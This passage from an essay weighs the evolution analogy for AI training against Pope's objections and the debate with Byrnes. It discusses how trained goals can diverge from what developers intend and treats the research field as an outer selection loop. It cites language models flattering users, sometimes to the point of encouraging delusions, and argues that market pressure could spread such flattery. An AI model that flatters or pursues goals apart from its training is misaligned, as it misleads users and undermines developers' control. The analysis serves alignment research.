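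The results with evolution strategies support part of this comparison. Averaging over a million mutated copies approximates one step of gradient descent, so population size cannot be the main difference between the two methods. But Hubinger and colleagues do not expect their analogy with evolution "to live up to intense scrutiny" and offer it mainly as an illustration, and partly as proof that such a thing can happen.

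Pope answers that gradient descent adjusts a network's behaviour directly, by changing the network after every batch of examples. Natural selection can change only the genome, which sets up a learning process and a reward system, and it cannot intervene when a child learns something that lowers its fitness. Pope therefore thinks that training an AI is more like one person's learning than like evolution. When he weighed the evidence on how a learner's values relate to its training, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and 4% to human evolution, though he later gave more weight to results from machine learning.

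*selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* adds that language models can represent ideas that no genome could encode. According to the essay, a leading model can already give an excellent definition of inclusive fitness. A developer can therefore try to tie a model's motives to a concept such as human welfare. Natural selection could not tie the motives of ancestral humans to the concept of fitness in this way.

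Pope is right about the mechanism, and it removes one cause of human divergence, since training does not have to pass everything through a genome. But controlling an agent's behaviour directly does not give direct control over its goals. Gradient descent could train the agent in the red-door mazes as precisely as anyone liked and still leave its goal undetermined.

*Brittle Unpredictable Proxies* cites flattery as a case where this has already happened. Language models learned to flatter users, sometimes to the point of encouraging delusions. This is weak evidence for a gap between training and goals, because users often reward flattery, and a model that flatters them for approval has learned what its training rewarded. The gap is between the reward and what the developers wanted, so the case is closer to Ev's mistakes than to a failure of selection.

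The comparison with evolution fits slightly better for models that reason at length before answering. A commenter on LessWrong suggested that a very long chain of reasoning is an inner optimization process that runs without supervision. Another replied that training can still adjust the model according to what the reasoning contains, whereas evolution cannot encode an animal's thoughts in its offspring's genes. The model also keeps what it knows about human values when the chain ends, so it does not start from nothing as a newborn does.

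### The research field as the outer loop

Another objection is that the real outer loop is the whole research field. Companies and laboratories train many models. The methods that do best on benchmarks attract money and imitators, and the rest disappear. Byrnes put a version of this objection to Pope, pointing out that this outer loop has billions of times less optimization power than the training runs inside it, that many training objectives contain nothing about human values, and that some developers test for safety only when a run has finished. On this view, the world as a whole may already meet the conditions that Pope thought no sensible developer would create.

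Pope replied that no developer is likely to suddenly gain 100,000 to a billion times as much computing power as any earlier developer, so AI should not see a jump in ability like the human one. Byrnes thought a jump might not require that much extra computing power, because a better algorithm could also make one run much more capable than earlier ones. Pope also said that nobody should want an AI to share the "goals" of this loop, such as impressing its developers or winning funding.

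The field's loop is weak when measured by how much information selection passes on. Gilestro counted over three million models on Hugging Face in 2026. If developers copied only the best of three million models each year, selection would pass on log₂(3,000,000), or about 21.5 bits a year. That is 215 bits in ten years, the same order of magnitude as the AmoebaNet search. The effective number of models is much lower, because most of them descend from a few base models. Picking the best of 16 base models each year would pass on 40 bits in ten years.

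However, the field can change things that the machine loops leave fixed, including the reward, the training data and the learning algorithm. Its engineers also revise their designs deliberately, which adds far more information than selection does. In Byrnes's preferred analogy, engineers take the place of evolution, the code that trains a model corresponds to the genome, and the training run corresponds to a lifetime of learning.

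Writers still disagree about how much control the engineers have. *selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* compares them to breeders, who choose both the surroundings and the trait they want. The If Anyone Builds It website compares their role to natural selection, because they keep whatever behaves well without knowing how it works inside. Both comparisons fit part of what engineers do, since they choose the reward deliberately, as a breeder would, but mostly by looking at behaviour.

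Developers also do not fully control what the field selects for. A company that makes its model flatter users a little more may gain customers, and its competitors may copy it. Flattery would then spread because it helps models survive in the market, even if every developer wanted to get rid of it. The habit would increase a model's fitness in the larger loop but diverge from what people want. Human drives, by contrast, suit the people who have them and diverge from evolutionary fitness.

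Automation could make this outer loop stronger. Lehman (2025), writing about an algorithm-discovery method by Oh and colleagues, calls meta-learning "in many ways analogous to human evolution", because a slow learning process designs a faster one. Lehman adds that meta-learning could in theory take over much of machine learning research. If an automated search could rewrite rewards as well as algorithms, it could change a learner's goals, as engineers do now, and try far more versions than they can examine one by one.
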